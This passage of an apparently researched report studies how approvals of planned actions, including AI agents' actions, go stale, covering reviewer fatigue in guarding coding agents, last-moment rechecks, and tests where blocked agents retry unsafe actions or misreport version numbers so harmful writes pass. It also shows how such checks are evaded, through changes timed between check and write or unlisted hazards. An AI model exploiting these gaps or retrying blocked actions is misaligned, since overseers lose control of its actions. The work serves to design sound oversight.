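| 100 tests (17 hours) | 33 tests (5.5 hours) | 6 tests (1 hour) |
| 10,000 tests (69 days) | 66 tests (11 hours) | 11 tests (2 hours) |

The delay grows with the logarithm of γ, so making false alarms a hundred times rarer only doubles it. The longer delay is well worth accepting for a plan that runs next month, but if a move starts in six hours, an alarm that takes 11 hours is no use. Faint changes also take much longer to detect than strong ones, as *Real-time financial surveillance via quickest change-point detection methods* (2015) points out.

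Better arithmetic can't get around this limit. Lorden showed that Page's method reaches it as γ grows, and *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (2026) notes that Moustakides later proved that the method solves Lorden's problem exactly. To detect the cable fault sooner without more false alarms, the clinic would need better evidence, for example by testing every minute or reading the network card's error counter. Good evidence can make the delay very short, as in the study of hallucination onset, which looks for the point where a language model starts making things up. With about 3.5 units of evidence per token (a word or part of a word) and one false alarm per 100 tokens, the shortest possible delay is about 1.3 tokens.

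Another version of the problem assumes that someone can say beforehand how likely the change is. Karunamuni and Zhang (1996), in *Empirical Bayes Detection of a Change in Distribution*, describe Shiryaev's solution for when the change has the same chance of arriving at every step. The best rule is to raise the alarm as soon as the probability that the change has happened passes a fixed level. This has the same form as the threshold in the cost rule, except that the software updates p after every reading.

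All of these methods assume that somebody knows how the readings behave before and after the change. They also detect any change in that behaviour, whether or not it matters to the plan.

The total delay before a decision is the time spent gathering evidence plus the time spent in the queue, and changing the trigger usually shortens one and lengthens the other. If a higher limit delays detection by five and a half hours but cuts the cases reaching the reviewer from 19.5 to 18 a day, the average decision comes a day and a half sooner after the alarm, a net gain of about a day. If the reviewer had plenty of spare time, the higher limit would barely shorten the queue, and the later detection would increase the total delay.

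### The filter and the override

Detection theory applies once somebody has decided what to look for. The philosopher Michael Bratman and the AI researchers David Israel and Martha Pollack considered the more general question of when an agent should reopen a plan at all. Their paper *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (1988) starts from the fact that thinking takes time and the world can change in the meantime. An agent that reconsidered its plans after every surprise would lose most of the benefit of having them.

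Their design has two parts that run in parallel. A compatibility filter rejects new options that conflict with the current plan, so the agent doesn't have to think about them. A filter override lets conflicting options through if they meet conditions the designer has specified. The agent then compares the new option with its plan and may well keep the plan, just as a re-review may end in renewed approval.

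An example is Rosie, an imaginary repair robot on its way to fix a computer screen. Rosie expects a burnt-out picture tube and brings a replacement.

| What Rosie finds | Does Rosie reconsider? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The contrast control is off | Yes | Turning it up is far cheaper, so the thought was worthwhile |
| The old tube is repairable | Yes | Repair is slightly better, but working this out cost more than it saved |
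| The old tube is repairable but close to failing | Yes | Rosie keeps the plan, and the thought was wasted |
| A spare tube of a worse kind | No | Nothing lost |
| A slightly better spare, easy to compare | No | Rosie misses a gain worth having |
| A slightly better spare, but comparing would disrupt other jobs | No | Rosie was right to carry on |

Bratman and colleagues call Rosie cautious when it reconsiders its plan and bold when it doesn't, and either can be a mistake. In the case of the repairable tube, Rosie changed its plan for the better but was still worse off for having stopped to think. So a change of plan doesn't by itself show that the trigger was right to fire, and a log that counts every revised plan as a success for the trigger would be misleading.

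They also argue that no design can avoid every mistake. If an agent reconsidered only when this would lead to a worthwhile change, it could skip the reconsidering and adopt the new option. The same argument applies to human approval. A trigger that fired exactly when a change would lead the reviewer to reject the plan would already match the reviewer's judgement, so the organisation could let it stop plans by itself. A trigger is useful because it takes less work than a human review, but for the same reason it will sometimes be wrong.

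A designer can still choose which mistakes the agent makes more often. If picture tubes are expensive, Rosie should reconsider whenever it might avoid using one, even though some of that thought will be wasted. If two tubes are nearly identical, it should not deliberate over which to use. Bratman and colleagues suggest in a footnote that an agent might adjust its own override, making it less sensitive after too much fruitless thought and more sensitive after too many missed opportunities.

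That would be risky for approvals, because the log records every needless alarm as a review that changed nothing, while a missed change leaves no entry unless something visibly goes wrong. Even then, nobody may connect the harm to an old approval. Software that adjusted itself from the log would therefore tend to become less sensitive over time. To correct for this, an organisation could send a reviewer a small random sample of cases where the trigger did not fire and count how many should have set it off.

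### Bold and cautious agents in Tileworld

Bratman and colleagues offered no experiments, but *Introducing the Tileworld* (Pollack and Ringuette, 1990) presented a simulator for running them. It puts a robot in a world that changes unpredictably, and experimenters can adjust both the robot and the world. Pollack and Ringuette expected the best strategy to depend heavily on the kind of world. The robot moves around a grid and scores points by filling holes, which appear and disappear while it is on its way. If the hole it is heading for vanishes, its plan becomes useless, and if another opens nearby, a different plan may be better.

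*Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents* (Kinny and Georgeff, 1991) compared bold and cautious agents in several kinds of environment, using a simplified simulation, and found that commitment to a plan can improve an agent's performance. *Principles of Intention Reconsideration* (Schut and Wooldridge, 2001) made a similar comparison, in which the bold agent finished its plan before considering another and the cautious agent made a new plan before every step. Schut and Wooldridge varied how fast the world changed, on a scale from 1 to 80, and how long planning took, from zero to four time steps. They ran 25 trials of 15,000 steps for each setting and measured the share of the possible score that the agent earned.

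When planning took no effort, the bold agent did better in worlds that changed slowly, and the cautious agent overtook it at a rate of change of about 28. As planning took more effort, the cautious agent's performance fell the most because it replanned at every step. Human re-review always takes effort, so the settings where planning took more effort are probably the better guide to it.

Schut and Wooldridge also tested an adaptive agent, which decides for itself when to reconsider. It estimates how many new holes have opened since it last made a plan and divides the average distance to a point on the grid by that number. It reconsiders if its current hole is farther away than the result. For example, if the average distance is 10 and the agent estimates that two new holes have opened, the result is 5, so it would keep going to a hole 4 squares away but reconsider one 7 squares away.

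The adaptive agent beat both other agents at every rate of change when planning took no time. When planning took four steps, it scored about the same as the bold agent but made far fewer moves. Its trigger depends on the usual rate of change and the time since the last plan, and doesn't respond to any particular event. For approvals, this would resemble an expiry date that comes sooner in a fast-changing setting and later for a plan that is nearly finished. Such a date could send the clinic's plan back to the reviewer even if nobody had thought of storms. However, Schut and Wooldridge gave the agent the correct rate of change and kept that rate fixed, whereas an organisation would have to estimate it.

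The adaptive agent reconsidered more often as planning became slower, which seems to contradict the rule that reviews should be rarer when they cost more. Schut and Wooldridge explain that more holes appear and disappear during a long planning period, so the plan goes out of date sooner. The result may also be partly due to the rule they programmed for Tileworld, which doesn't subtract the cost of planning as their general formula does.

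Pollack (1994), in *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy*, ran a larger test in a version of Tileworld where the robot also needed fuel and earned more for matching the shapes of tiles and holes. She compared 14 levels of commitment at 11 rates of change, with 51 trials of each combination. The levels ranged from seldom reconsidering a plan before finishing it to stopping to weigh every change the robot noticed.

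The most committed agent had the higher average score, though not by a huge margin. The difference was not statistically significant in the slowest world or the fastest. At speeds in between, the advantage of commitment rose with the rate of change and then fell. In a slow world the agent has time to consider everything, so a filter helps little. As the world speeds up, there is more to consider and less time to do it, so the filter helps more. In a very fast world the agent can complete only a few tasks, so each good opportunity the filter rejects is a bigger loss. Past a certain point, making the agent even more or less committed made no difference.

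The cautious agent's better performance in fast-changing worlds doesn't necessarily conflict with this. It came when planning took no time, while Pollack's agents always lost time by thinking, and the two Tileworlds also had different tasks. The experiments suggest that the right sensitivity depends on both how fast the world changes and how long a review takes, so a setting that works for one team's approvals may be wrong for another's.

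The Tileworld results give much weaker grounds for boldness in general, because a Tileworld agent that sticks to a bad plan only misses some points and can soon fill another hole. An executor that deletes the clinic's only good database can't make up for the loss by doing its next job well. The Tileworld agent also reconsiders its own plans, and its judgment doesn't get worse with repetition, as a human reviewer's might.

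### A reviewer who tires

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, drops that last assumption. The paper concerns first-time approval of a coding agent's actions, so nothing in it goes stale, but the trade-off is the same. A program called a guard gives each action a risk score from 0 to 100, lets low-scoring actions run and sends the rest to a human. The human's chance of catching a dangerous action after ℓ reviews is

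r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C)).

The reviewer has a capacity of C reviews and catches every problem up to that point. Each further review lowers the chance of catching a problem by two percentage points, to a minimum of 20 per cent. With a capacity of 25, the chance is 50 per cent at the 50th review and reaches the minimum at the 65th.

Turan applied this to 125 actions and deliberately included many hard ones, such as disguised commands and harmless commands that look alarming. Turan labeled 42 of the actions as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as ones that should never run. The simulation counts the last two groups, 83 actions, as dangerous. It varies how many actions the guard sends to the reviewer and counts the dangerous ones that get through, either because the guard let them run or because the tired reviewer approved them.

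| Reviewer's capacity | Best share of actions to send | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the guard sends everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

At a capacity of 25, sending 64 per cent of the actions to review lets about 35 of the 83 dangerous ones through, and sending all of them lets about 47 through. Turan attributes these poor results to a weak guard on a hard set of actions, and claims only that safety improves with more review up to a point and then gets worse.

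The same paper shows that the best policy depends heavily on whether the reviewer tires. In a separate calculation with no fatigue, Turan treated letting through an action that should never run as 50 times as bad as a needless alarm. The best policy was then to send almost everything to the human. The cost rule leads to the same policy, since with those numbers even a 2 per cent chance of such an action justifies a review. Once the reviewer tires, sending everything becomes worse than holding a third of the actions back.

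Turan acknowledges choosing the fatigue curve without fitting it to data on people. Fatigue among reviewers is well documented, but this slope and floor are guesses. When the guard sends every action to the reviewer, its scores have no effect, and the result depends only on the curve and the order of the actions. If the dangerous actions were spread evenly through the 125, the formula would let just over half of them through, close to the 57 per cent in the simulation. Turan also acknowledges that it is generous to assume a fresh reviewer never errs.

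The labels have weaknesses too. To see how far reviewers would agree on what is risky, Turan had three language-model personas label the actions, one cautious, one pragmatic and one strict about compliance. Their agreement was moderate, at 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The pragmatic persona called 87 actions safe, and the cautious one 45. Human reviewers might agree more or less than this.

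The formula also has no term for rest, and including one could reverse which trigger performs better. In the invented organisation with 1,000 changes a week, suppose the reviewer has a capacity of 25. If fatigue builds up all week, the reviewer catches only about 53 per cent of the material changes among the sensitive trigger's 108 cases, so that trigger stops about 5 of the 10 material changes, while the strict one stops 7. If the reviewer starts fresh each morning, the sensitive trigger's 22 cases a day never exceed the capacity, and it stops 9.5.

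## Scripted tests of software that sorts harmless changes from harmful ones

Scripted tests use working software to measure the trigger error rates that the simulations assumed. A programmer sets up an action, changes the data it relies on at a chosen moment, and records whether the software stops the action. Stale approvals occur in real products. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) examined 17 security advisories about faults since fixed in three AI agent products. In five of the advisories, an approval had remained valid after a change in the facts it depended on, such as a rewritten script.

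### Three checks just before the action

Software can recheck an approved action at the last moment in at least three ways.

- An any-change check stops the action if anything in the monitored system has changed since the agent last looked. The system keeps one counter, which goes up with every change, and the software compares it with its earlier value.
- A record check stops the action if a record that the agent read has changed. Each record has its own version number, so changes to other records don't matter.
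- A condition check stops the action only if a stated condition is now false. Unlike the other two, it would ignore the clinic's harmless loss of disk space.

The any-change check is the simplest to build because nobody has to decide which changes matter. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) compares ways of keeping an approval valid while an agent's own memory and tools change. It concludes that tying the approval to an exact fingerprint of the agent's state detects every change but rejects many harmless ones. *Matoi* (2026) describes a similar problem, in which software has to repeat its analysis after unrelated changes. A condition check avoids this waste, but somebody has to write the conditions or derive them from the plan by regression.

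### Paired changes in ShiftGuard

*Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) compares all three checks using a test called ShiftGuard, released in September 2026 and later extended to a real database. The test covers sixteen operations used to run computer systems, including restarting a failed job, deleting an unused file and granting someone a role. No human approves anything. An agent reads data and proposes an action, and the data may change before the action takes effect.

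For each operation, Zheng and colleagues paired changes that make the action unsafe with similar changes that leave it safe. In one case, an agent has read that a snapshot (a saved copy of some data) passed validation, and is about to promote it, making it the official copy. The harmful change marks the validation as failed, and one harmless change updates a number used for audits. Both of these changes raise the record's version from 17 to 18. Another harmless change adds a note to the monitoring data and leaves the record at version 17.

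The tests ran scripted versions of all sixteen operations on PostgreSQL, a widely used database, with each change timed to occur between the agent's reading and its writing. Each check went through 3,520 trials: 1,600 with a harmful change, 1,600 with a harmless one and 320 with no change.

| Check | Harmful changes blocked | Harmless changes blocked | Actions completed, of the 1,920 that were still safe |
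|---|---|---|---|
| Any change | 100% | 100% | 320 |
| Record | 100% | 80% | 640 |
| Condition | 100% | 0% | 1,920 |

With no check at all, every one of the 1,600 harmful changes led to an unsafe write.

The figures for harmless changes depend on how Zheng and colleagues built the test. They placed 1,280 of the 1,600 harmless changes in the record the agent had read, and the record check blocked all of those and none of the others, a needless-block rate of 80 per cent. In a separate experiment, changes arrived at random times while agents worked. With sixteen programs making changes, the record check needlessly stopped 4.8 per cent of attempts when a tenth of the changes were harmless, and 45.5 per cent when seven tenths were.

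The condition check's score of zero also follows from the test's design. The test counts a change as harmless if the stated condition still holds, so a correctly written condition check can't block it. The more useful finding is that the database can test the condition and make the change in a single step, in about 0.2 milliseconds, so no other change can happen in between.

Checking the condition and writing the data in a single step matters most if someone can choose when to interfere. When the software did these in separate steps, every harmful change timed to land between them got through, as if there had been no check. When changes arrived at random, at most 0.2 per cent of these two-step attempts were unsafe, presumably because the gap was so short. A recheck a moment before the clinic's move would therefore catch nearly all ordinary changes to its conditions, but it might not stop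 an attacker.

### Changes that no condition covers

Zheng and colleagues then tried five changes that made an action unsafe without making any of its stated conditions false. They ran each one 20 times, and the condition check missed it every time.

| Change before the action | Any-change and record checks | Condition check |
|---|---|---|
| The approval for granting a role expires | Stop the action | Misses it |
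| A newer snapshot becomes the official one | Stop the action | Misses it |
| Someone else starts replacing the same password or key | Stop the action | Misses it |
| Another job starts using a file due for deletion | Miss it | Misses it |
| The quota for extra computing workers runs out | Miss it | Misses it |

The expired approval is the test case closest to this report's subject. The condition for granting a role requires the approval field to read "approved". The test marks the expiry in a different field, so the approval field still reads "approved" and the condition holds. The record check detects the expiry only because the test writes it into the record. If the approval had an end date instead, neither the record nor its version number would change when that date passed, so the software would have to compare the date with the current time.

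The any-change check missed two of the five because its counter didn't cover the tables that hold file references and quotas, much as the clinic's records didn't include a weather forecast. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes a system that numbers each change in an agent's authority and rejects approvals with an old number. The paper similarly warns that a current number doesn't establish that the conditions behind a particular approval hold.

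Zheng and colleagues also tested the effect of removing other clauses from the stated conditions. Without the clause requiring current permission, the check missed every change of permission. Reading permission from an out-of-date copy was just as bad. Removing only the clause on data integrity made no difference, because the clause against repeating a completed action happened to catch the same cases. When they removed both, a quarter of the partly completed actions in the test led to unsafe writes. A clause that looks redundant may therefore be the only protection if another clause is wrong.

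Adding a missing condition doesn't always prevent a harmful change. For the file that another job had begun to use, the researchers added a condition that no job refers to the file. This worked if the other job had finished recording its reference. If the recording was still under way when the deletion began, the check read the table as it had been a moment earlier, and the software deleted the file in all 100 trials even though it was in use. The researchers then made both programs lock the file's record first, so that one had to wait for the other. This prevented every unsafe deletion and added about 0.2 milliseconds, but it works only if every program that might make the change also locks the record first.

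Software that tests changes one at a time can also miss changes that are harmful only in combination. *When AI Agents Commit* (He and Yu, 2026) gives the example of an order for 60 units, which must not exceed a cap when added to existing commitments. One of the paper's printed figures breaks the cap by itself, so the example here uses a smaller one. Suppose existing commitments are 20 and the cap is 100. If commitments rise to 35, the total is 95, which is allowed. If instead the cap falls to 80, the total is 80, which is also allowed. If both happen, the total of 95 exceeds the cap of 80. Software that tests each change against the old value of the other quantity will accept both, so it needs to check the two current values together.

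### When the model supplies the version number

To check a record, the software must know which version the agent read. Some tools let the language model include this information in its request. Zheng and colleagues replayed 3,456 proposals from three small models and found that this method allowed unsafe writes in 4.9 per cent of decisions. There were no unsafe writes when the software recorded the version as it supplied the data.

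The unsafe writes happen when the model gives a wrong version number that matches the record's current version. Suppose the model reads version 17 but puts 18 in its request. If a harmful change then raises the record to version 18, the check passes. Phi-4-mini, one of the three models, gave the wrong version in 43.7 per cent of its proposals, and 14.7 per cent of its decisions led to unsafe writes. Models that copied the number correctly caused few or no unsafe writes.

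A larger model would probably copy numbers more reliably, but this isn't necessary because the software already has a record of which version it supplied. Similarly, the approval system should keep its own copy of the conditions the human reviewer approved, because an error in the executor's report of them can make a stale approval look current.

### How the notice affects the next attempt

A blocked agent may try again. Zheng and colleagues tested four kinds of notice on 1,839 blocked proposals from four small models, in situations where no retry was safe. The table shows the share of blocks after which the agent retried the same action.

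| Content of the notice | All four models | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The version changed, with a possibly outdated copy of the data | 48.2% | 96.5% | 26.9% |
| The version changed, with the true current data | 26.6% | 86.7% | 1.2% |
| A condition failed, with the true current data | 5.2% | 13.3% | 0% |
| Which condition failed, and the value found | 1.6% | 4.6% | 0% |

Nearly half of the fall from 48.2 to 1.6 per cent came from giving the agent the true data, rather than from wording. Telling the agent that a condition had failed accounted for most of the rest. Naming the condition took off only another 3.6 points, less than the five points the researchers had set before the experiment as the smallest difference worth counting. Qwen almost stopped retrying once it had the true data, while Llama usually kept trying until it was told that a condition had failed.

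The software still checked any retry, so a poor notice didn't by itself lead to harm. But if every blocked attempt goes to a reviewer, retries would add to their workload. Every case in this experiment was harmful, so the results don't show whether clearer notices also make agents give up on actions that would have been safe to retry.

### ATR and the £80 refund

ShiftGuard's checks either stop an action or let it through. *From Version Conflicts to Decision Conflicts* (Lyu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called ATR with four possible outcomes. Three of the four authors work for the technology company Huawei.

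In the main example, an agent proposes an £80 refund and waits for approval. ATR records five conditions: the order arrived, the item is defective, nobody has issued a refund yet, £80 is within the agent's current limit of £100, and the agent has authority to make refunds. When some data changes, ATR looks up which conditions depend on it, retests those and chooses an outcome.

| Change | Outcome | What happens to the refund |
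|---|---|---|
| The limit falls to £90 | Keep | It goes ahead, since £80 is still allowed |
| The customer's display name changes | Refresh | The software updates the name and goes ahead |
| The item turns out not to be defective | Replan | The agent drops this refund and may consider another response |
| The limit falls to £50 | Block | It stops |
| Another worker issues the refund | Block | It stops |

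If several conditions fail, ATR applies the most severe outcome. It also blocks the action when it can't test a safety or authority condition, such as when the service that stores the limit doesn't respond.

None of the four outcomes sends the action back to a reviewer. Keeping or refreshing the action leaves the approval in force, and replanning produces a different plan, which would need its own approval. Blocking covers two situations that an organisation may want to handle differently. A duplicate refund should stop without review because there is nothing to decide. But when the limit falls to £50, a manager with a higher limit might still want to approve the refund, so that case should probably go to a person.

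Refreshing also needs care, because it changes a detail after approval. A new display name doesn't matter if the payment system identifies customers by account number, but it could matter a lot if the name determines who gets the money. Under ATR, a programmer has to decide beforehand whether such a change matters.

Lyu and colleagues ran ATR 210,000 times, and it gave the expected outcome every time. These runs repeated only 15 cases, with five changes in each of three settings: refunds, repairs to cloud computing systems, and purchasing. ATR applies fixed rules, so running the same case thousands of times mainly measures its speed. The total isn't evidence that ATR can handle thousands of different situations, and Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that the runs aren't distinct scenarios.

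They also tested ATR with an incomplete record of which condition depends on which data. In randomly chosen runs, they deleted the only link between a changed value and the condition it affected, so ATR missed the change. ATR allowed 0.95 per cent of the unsafe actions when they deleted the link in 1 per cent of runs, 5.05 per cent when they deleted it in 5 per cent, and 9.97 per cent when they deleted it in 10 per cent.

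Testing every condition each time would avoid most of this risk, because the software wouldn't need the links. Full testing took about 40 microseconds in the main experiment, compared with 11 for ATR. When the agent had recorded about 4,000 readings, it took 2.6 milliseconds, compared with 9 microseconds for ATR, but even that is trivial next to the time a human approval takes. For plans that wait hours or days for a reviewer, there seems little reason to accept extra missed changes for speed.

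### An insurance claim that grows after approval

*Runtime Control for AI Agents* (Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues, 2026) starts from an insurance claim. An agent approves a payment of $4,800 under a rule that claims below $5,000 need no senior review. Before the payment goes out, a new estimate raises the loss to $7,200. The paper's software stores the inputs behind each approval, marks the approval as stale when one of them changes, and makes a new decision before the payment.

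To test their software, the researchers wrote 42 short case histories, 27 with a specified failure and 15 without one. They replayed these through the software and through a version that evaluated each action only once.

| Measure | Judged once | Judged again after relevant changes |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions that took effect, of 23 that should not have | 15 | 1 |
| Actions sent to a person, of 43 proposed | 5 | 14 |
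| Sound cases held up needlessly, of 15 | 0 | 1 |

The one remaining harmful action began while its approval was still valid, but the facts changed before it finished, and someone then had to compensate for the effect. In the sound case that the software delayed, the amount had changed but stayed within the same limit. ATR would have kept such an action, as it keeps the refund when the limit falls to £90. Bhadane and colleagues' software reacts when a stored input changes, even if the new value still meets the rule, so it is closer to a narrow record check than to a condition check.

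Nine more referrals for 14 fewer harmful actions seems a good trade-off, but it would probably be less favourable in practice. Of the 43 proposed actions, 23 should not have gone ahead, a far higher share than most organisations would expect.

The comparison is also easy to win, because the rival version could not reconsider anything. Bhadane and colleagues acknowledge that a policy check at the time of payment could detect many of the same changes. For the claim, the check would only need to compare $7,200 with $5,000. Two of the four authors list runctrl email addresses. Runctrl is apparently a venture named after the runtime control that the paper proposes, so they may have a commercial interest in the result.

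They also compared two ways of deciding which changes count. On five cases with between 10 and 20 irrelevant events each, treating every change as relevant caused 74 repeat decisions and cancelled five approvals that were still good. Watching only the listed inputs caused no repeat decisions and cancelled no good approvals. Both methods found all 15 stale approvals in the main set, which is expected because the same people listed the inputs and wrote the events.

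### Tests written by the people who built the software

All three projects have this problem. Zheng and colleagues wrote both the conditions and the scoring program for the same set of tasks. In ATR's tests, the business rule that defined each change also supplied the right answer. Perfect or nearly perfect scores therefore show that the software applies its rules correctly, even when data changes at awkward moments. They don't measure how often a real reviewer's conditions would cover the changes that a clinic or an insurer faces.

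The five unlisted hazards in ShiftGuard are the closest evidence on how often material changes fall outside the listed conditions, but they can't provide a rate either. Zheng and colleagues chose them because the conditions didn't cover them, so the condition check was bound to miss them. In practice, it might miss one material change in fifty or one in two.

In a better test, reviewers would write conditions for real plans before seeing what happened next. Researchers could then take the later changes from the organisation's own logs and have other people judge which ones were material. The share of material changes that left every condition true would be the condition check's miss rate. Lyu and colleagues move towards this by recommending tests on records from working systems and a measure of how often software gets the conditions wrong. The test should also include human reviewers, because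 the scripted tests don't show whether the person who receives a case would decide correctly.

### If the value changes back

Suppose the refund limit falls from £100 to £50 on Monday and returns to £100 on Tuesday, before the agent has paid. All five conditions hold again, but the designers of these systems disagree about whether the old approval should still count.

Once a relevant input has changed, the software built by Bhadane and colleagues treats the old approval as permanently stale, even if the input returns to its earlier value, because the change stays in the log. The software then makes a new decision from the current facts, which may or may not involve a person. Checking a record's version number has the same effect, since the number rises with every change and never falls. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) proposes a similar rule for restoring an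 earlier version of an agent. The organisation can bring the old version back quickly, but it needs new evidence and a new authorisation, and the old permissions don't return with it.

ATR tests conditions against current values, so the refund would pass on Tuesday under its rules. ShiftGuard's condition check works the same way. He and Yu propose a strict rule: everything the agent relied on must match its earlier value when the action takes effect. A simple value that has changed and then changed back can satisfy this rule, unless the software also recorded a version number for it.

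Reviving a cancelled approval makes sense when values fluctuate or sensors make mistakes. Suppose that each hour the clinic's calendar has a 1 per cent chance of wrongly showing, for a few minutes, that the clinic is open. Over the two days between approval and move, the chance of at least one such error is 38 per cent. Software that monitored the calendar constantly and cancelled approvals permanently would therefore end more than a third of sound approvals. A single check at the start of the move would encounter such an error less than 1 per cent of the time.

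When actions share a budget, one action's spending can cause another to be denied after it was approved. *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (2026) describes an action that goes to a reviewer when nine of ten credits are already spent. Another action uses the last credit while the reviewer is deciding, so a recheck denies the approved one. The budget covers a rolling period, so credit becomes available again as older spending drops out. If a temporary shortage was the only problem, asking the reviewer again would probably add little.

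The case against revival is that a change can have effects that remain after it is reversed. If the clinic decides on Friday to open on Saturday night and cancels the plan on Saturday morning, the calendar again shows the clinic as closed. In the meantime, the receptionists may have booked patients for that night, and some may still turn up. Programmers call a version of this the ABA problem: a value goes from A to B and back to A, and a program that checks only the current value does not detect either change.

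Withdrawn permission is different from a changed fact. If the reviewer cancels the approval on Friday, only the reviewer or someone with the same authority should be able to restore it. A later check of the disk space or the calendar should not, because the reviewer may have had a reason the conditions don't cover.

*Guarded Commits* (Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues, 2026) offers a compromise that would suit many changes of fact. The software it describes may reuse an earlier human decision if the policy is the same, the current situation matches the one the person reviewed, and the reviewer's credentials are still good enough. It writes a new record that refers to the earlier decision and contains the results of the new checks, rather than reactivating the old approval. If any check fails, the case goes back to a person.

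This avoids another review and leaves evidence of why the software relied on an old decision. But Bindschaedler and colleagues warn that reuse is safe only if the comparison includes every input that matters to the decision, or another check covers what it leaves out. At the clinic, the software should compare the calendar on Saturday with the calendar on Thursday and also confirm that the appointment book has nobody down for Saturday night.

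## Measurements of how long an approval stays valid

The researchers chose when each change happened in the scripted tests, so the results can't show how long an approval usually stays valid. An organisation needs some idea of this before it puts an expiry date on approvals. The clinic's approval could expire at a fixed time, such as noon on Sunday, or when an event occurs, such as a change in the opening hours. Software could also estimate how much longer the approval will stay valid, for example from how fast the new server's disk is filling up.

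### The same action judged eight steps later

Shraga, Eshel and Gorelik (2026), in *Approved Too Late*, measured how quickly approvals go out of date in five simulated systems that adjust themselves as conditions change. One is a network of small connected devices that changes its communication settings when there is interference. The others tune a cloud-computing simulator, repair an online marketplace, switch between object-detection models, and assign jobs to servers. In their setup, a controller proposes an action and a language model approves or rejects it while the system keeps changing. No human takes part, and the delay may be seconds rather than days, but the problem is the same as at the clinic.

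The researchers recorded each system as it ran, then tested every proposed action twice with the same fixed rule, once against the situation at the time and once against a later one. In the device network, the rule allows an action as long as packet loss, the share of data lost in transit, is no more than 0.10. The main comparison uses a gap of eight steps, where a step is one round of the system's control loop. If a round takes a quarter of a second, an approval that takes two seconds is eight steps old when the system acts on it. The length of a step can differ between systems, so the five results don't cover equal lengths of time.

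Eight steps later, the rule gave a different answer in 5.3 per cent of cases in the job system and 48.4 per cent in the device network, with the other three in between. These figures include missed opportunities, where an action that was unacceptable at first became acceptable. The rate of stale approvals, which is the share of actions acceptable when the system approved them that had since become unacceptable, was between 3.4 and 24.7 per cent.

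Age was a poor guide to whether an approval was still valid in most of the systems. In the device network and the cloud simulator, the answer had changed in about 48 per cent of cases after one step, and the rate hardly moved after that. Two unrelated coin tosses differ about as often, so the first answer was probably almost no help in predicting the next one. An expiry date of one step would have been nearly as bad as one of eight. The rate clearly rose with age only in the marketplace, from 16.5 per cent after one step to 32.7 per cent after eight.

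In a separate audit, Shraga and colleagues had four language models approve actions in the device network. Eight steps later, 11.5 to 36.8 per cent of the approved actions were unacceptable, depending on the model. These figures include actions that were already unacceptable when approved, so they don't measure the rate of stale approvals. Each model also approved a different set of actions, so the figures can't be used to rank the models.

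### Estimating how much time is left

Shraga and colleagues also propose a filter, the Freshness-Bounded Shield, that gives each approval its own lifetime. It divides the distance to the limit by the amount the reading has recently been moving:

validity horizon = (limit − current value) / recent movement per step

Suppose packet loss is 0.06, the limit is 0.10, and the reading has been moving by about 0.01 a step. The horizon is (0.10 − 0.06) / 0.01, or four steps. If the action takes effect within four steps, it goes ahead. If it would take eight steps, the shield rejects the approval and the system uses a fallback chosen beforehand.

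The shield measures recent movement as a running average of the size of each change, ignoring direction. At each step, it adds a tenth of the latest change to nine tenths of the old average. A reading that bounces between 0.06 and 0.07 therefore gets a short horizon even if it never comes near the limit, and the shield may reject approvals that would have stayed valid. A cap keeps the horizon finite when a reading happens to be still.

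For each method, the table shows the percentage of approvals it let through that had become unacceptable after eight steps. Two of the methods use only half of the formula.

| Simulated system | No filter | Full shield | Distance to the limit only | Recent movement only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Device network | 24.0 | 0 | 0 | 23.9 |
| Cloud simulator | 24.7 | 0 | 0 | 24.0 |
| Marketplace | 13.8 | 1.8 | 0 | 8.9 |
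| Object detection | 6.8 | 0 | 0 | 6.7 |
| Job assignment | 3.4 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |

Distance alone has the best result here, but a filter that rejected nearly everything would also score close to zero. The paper doesn't report how many good approvals each method blocked, and it measures how blocking affects performance only in the device network, using the average score per run. That score was −960 both without a filter and with the shield, −1,050 with distance alone, and −1,200 with a fixed deadline. So the shield removed the stale approvals with no visible loss in performance, though only in one system and at one delay.

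The fixed deadline's bad score is weaker evidence against deadlines than it looks, because every approval in this test was exactly eight steps old. A deadline could only accept them all or block them all. It presumably blocked them all and left the network running on its fallback. A deadline might do better when approvals vary in age.

The shield fails when packet loss jumps suddenly, because it sets the number of allowed steps using the average recent movement rather than the largest possible one. If packet loss never moved by more than 0.01 a step, four steps would be safe, since the reading could reach at most 0.10. But if interference raises packet loss from 0.06 to 0.11 in a single step, the approval is stale after one step, while the shield still allows four. The jump then raises the running average only from 0.01 to 0.014.

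Most of the material changes at the clinic would be sudden rather than gradual. Free disk space falls gradually, so if the disk has 250 GB free, needs at least 200 GB and loses 10 GB an hour, it will reach its limit in about five hours. The opening hours have no margin that shrinks over time, because the clinic is either closed on Saturday night or it isn't. The simulations also suited the shield unusually well, because the shield monitored the same reading that the rule used to decide which actions were acceptable.

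Software that can reread the disk before acting should do so, and an estimate of how long the approval will stay valid then adds little. The estimate is more useful before asking for approval. If the current figures are expected to hold for five hours and the reviewer usually takes a day to answer, there is little point in asking for approval based on them.

### What makes a Terraform plan stale

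Terraform, a tool from the software company HashiCorp, sets up and changes servers and networks. HashiCorp's *Running Terraform in automation* describes a routine much like the clinic's, in which Terraform writes a plan, a person reviews it, and Terraform applies it. A team can save the plan in a file and apply it later. According to HashiCorp's *terraform apply command*, Terraform applies a saved plan without a confirmation prompt, because passing it the file counts as approval.

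Terraform does make one check. It keeps a record of everything it manages, and each new version of the record gets a higher serial number. The saved plan contains the serial number of the version it started from and an identifier for that series of records. A reply in the forum thread *Question on "Error: Saved plan is stale"* explains that both must exactly match the latest version when someone applies the plan.

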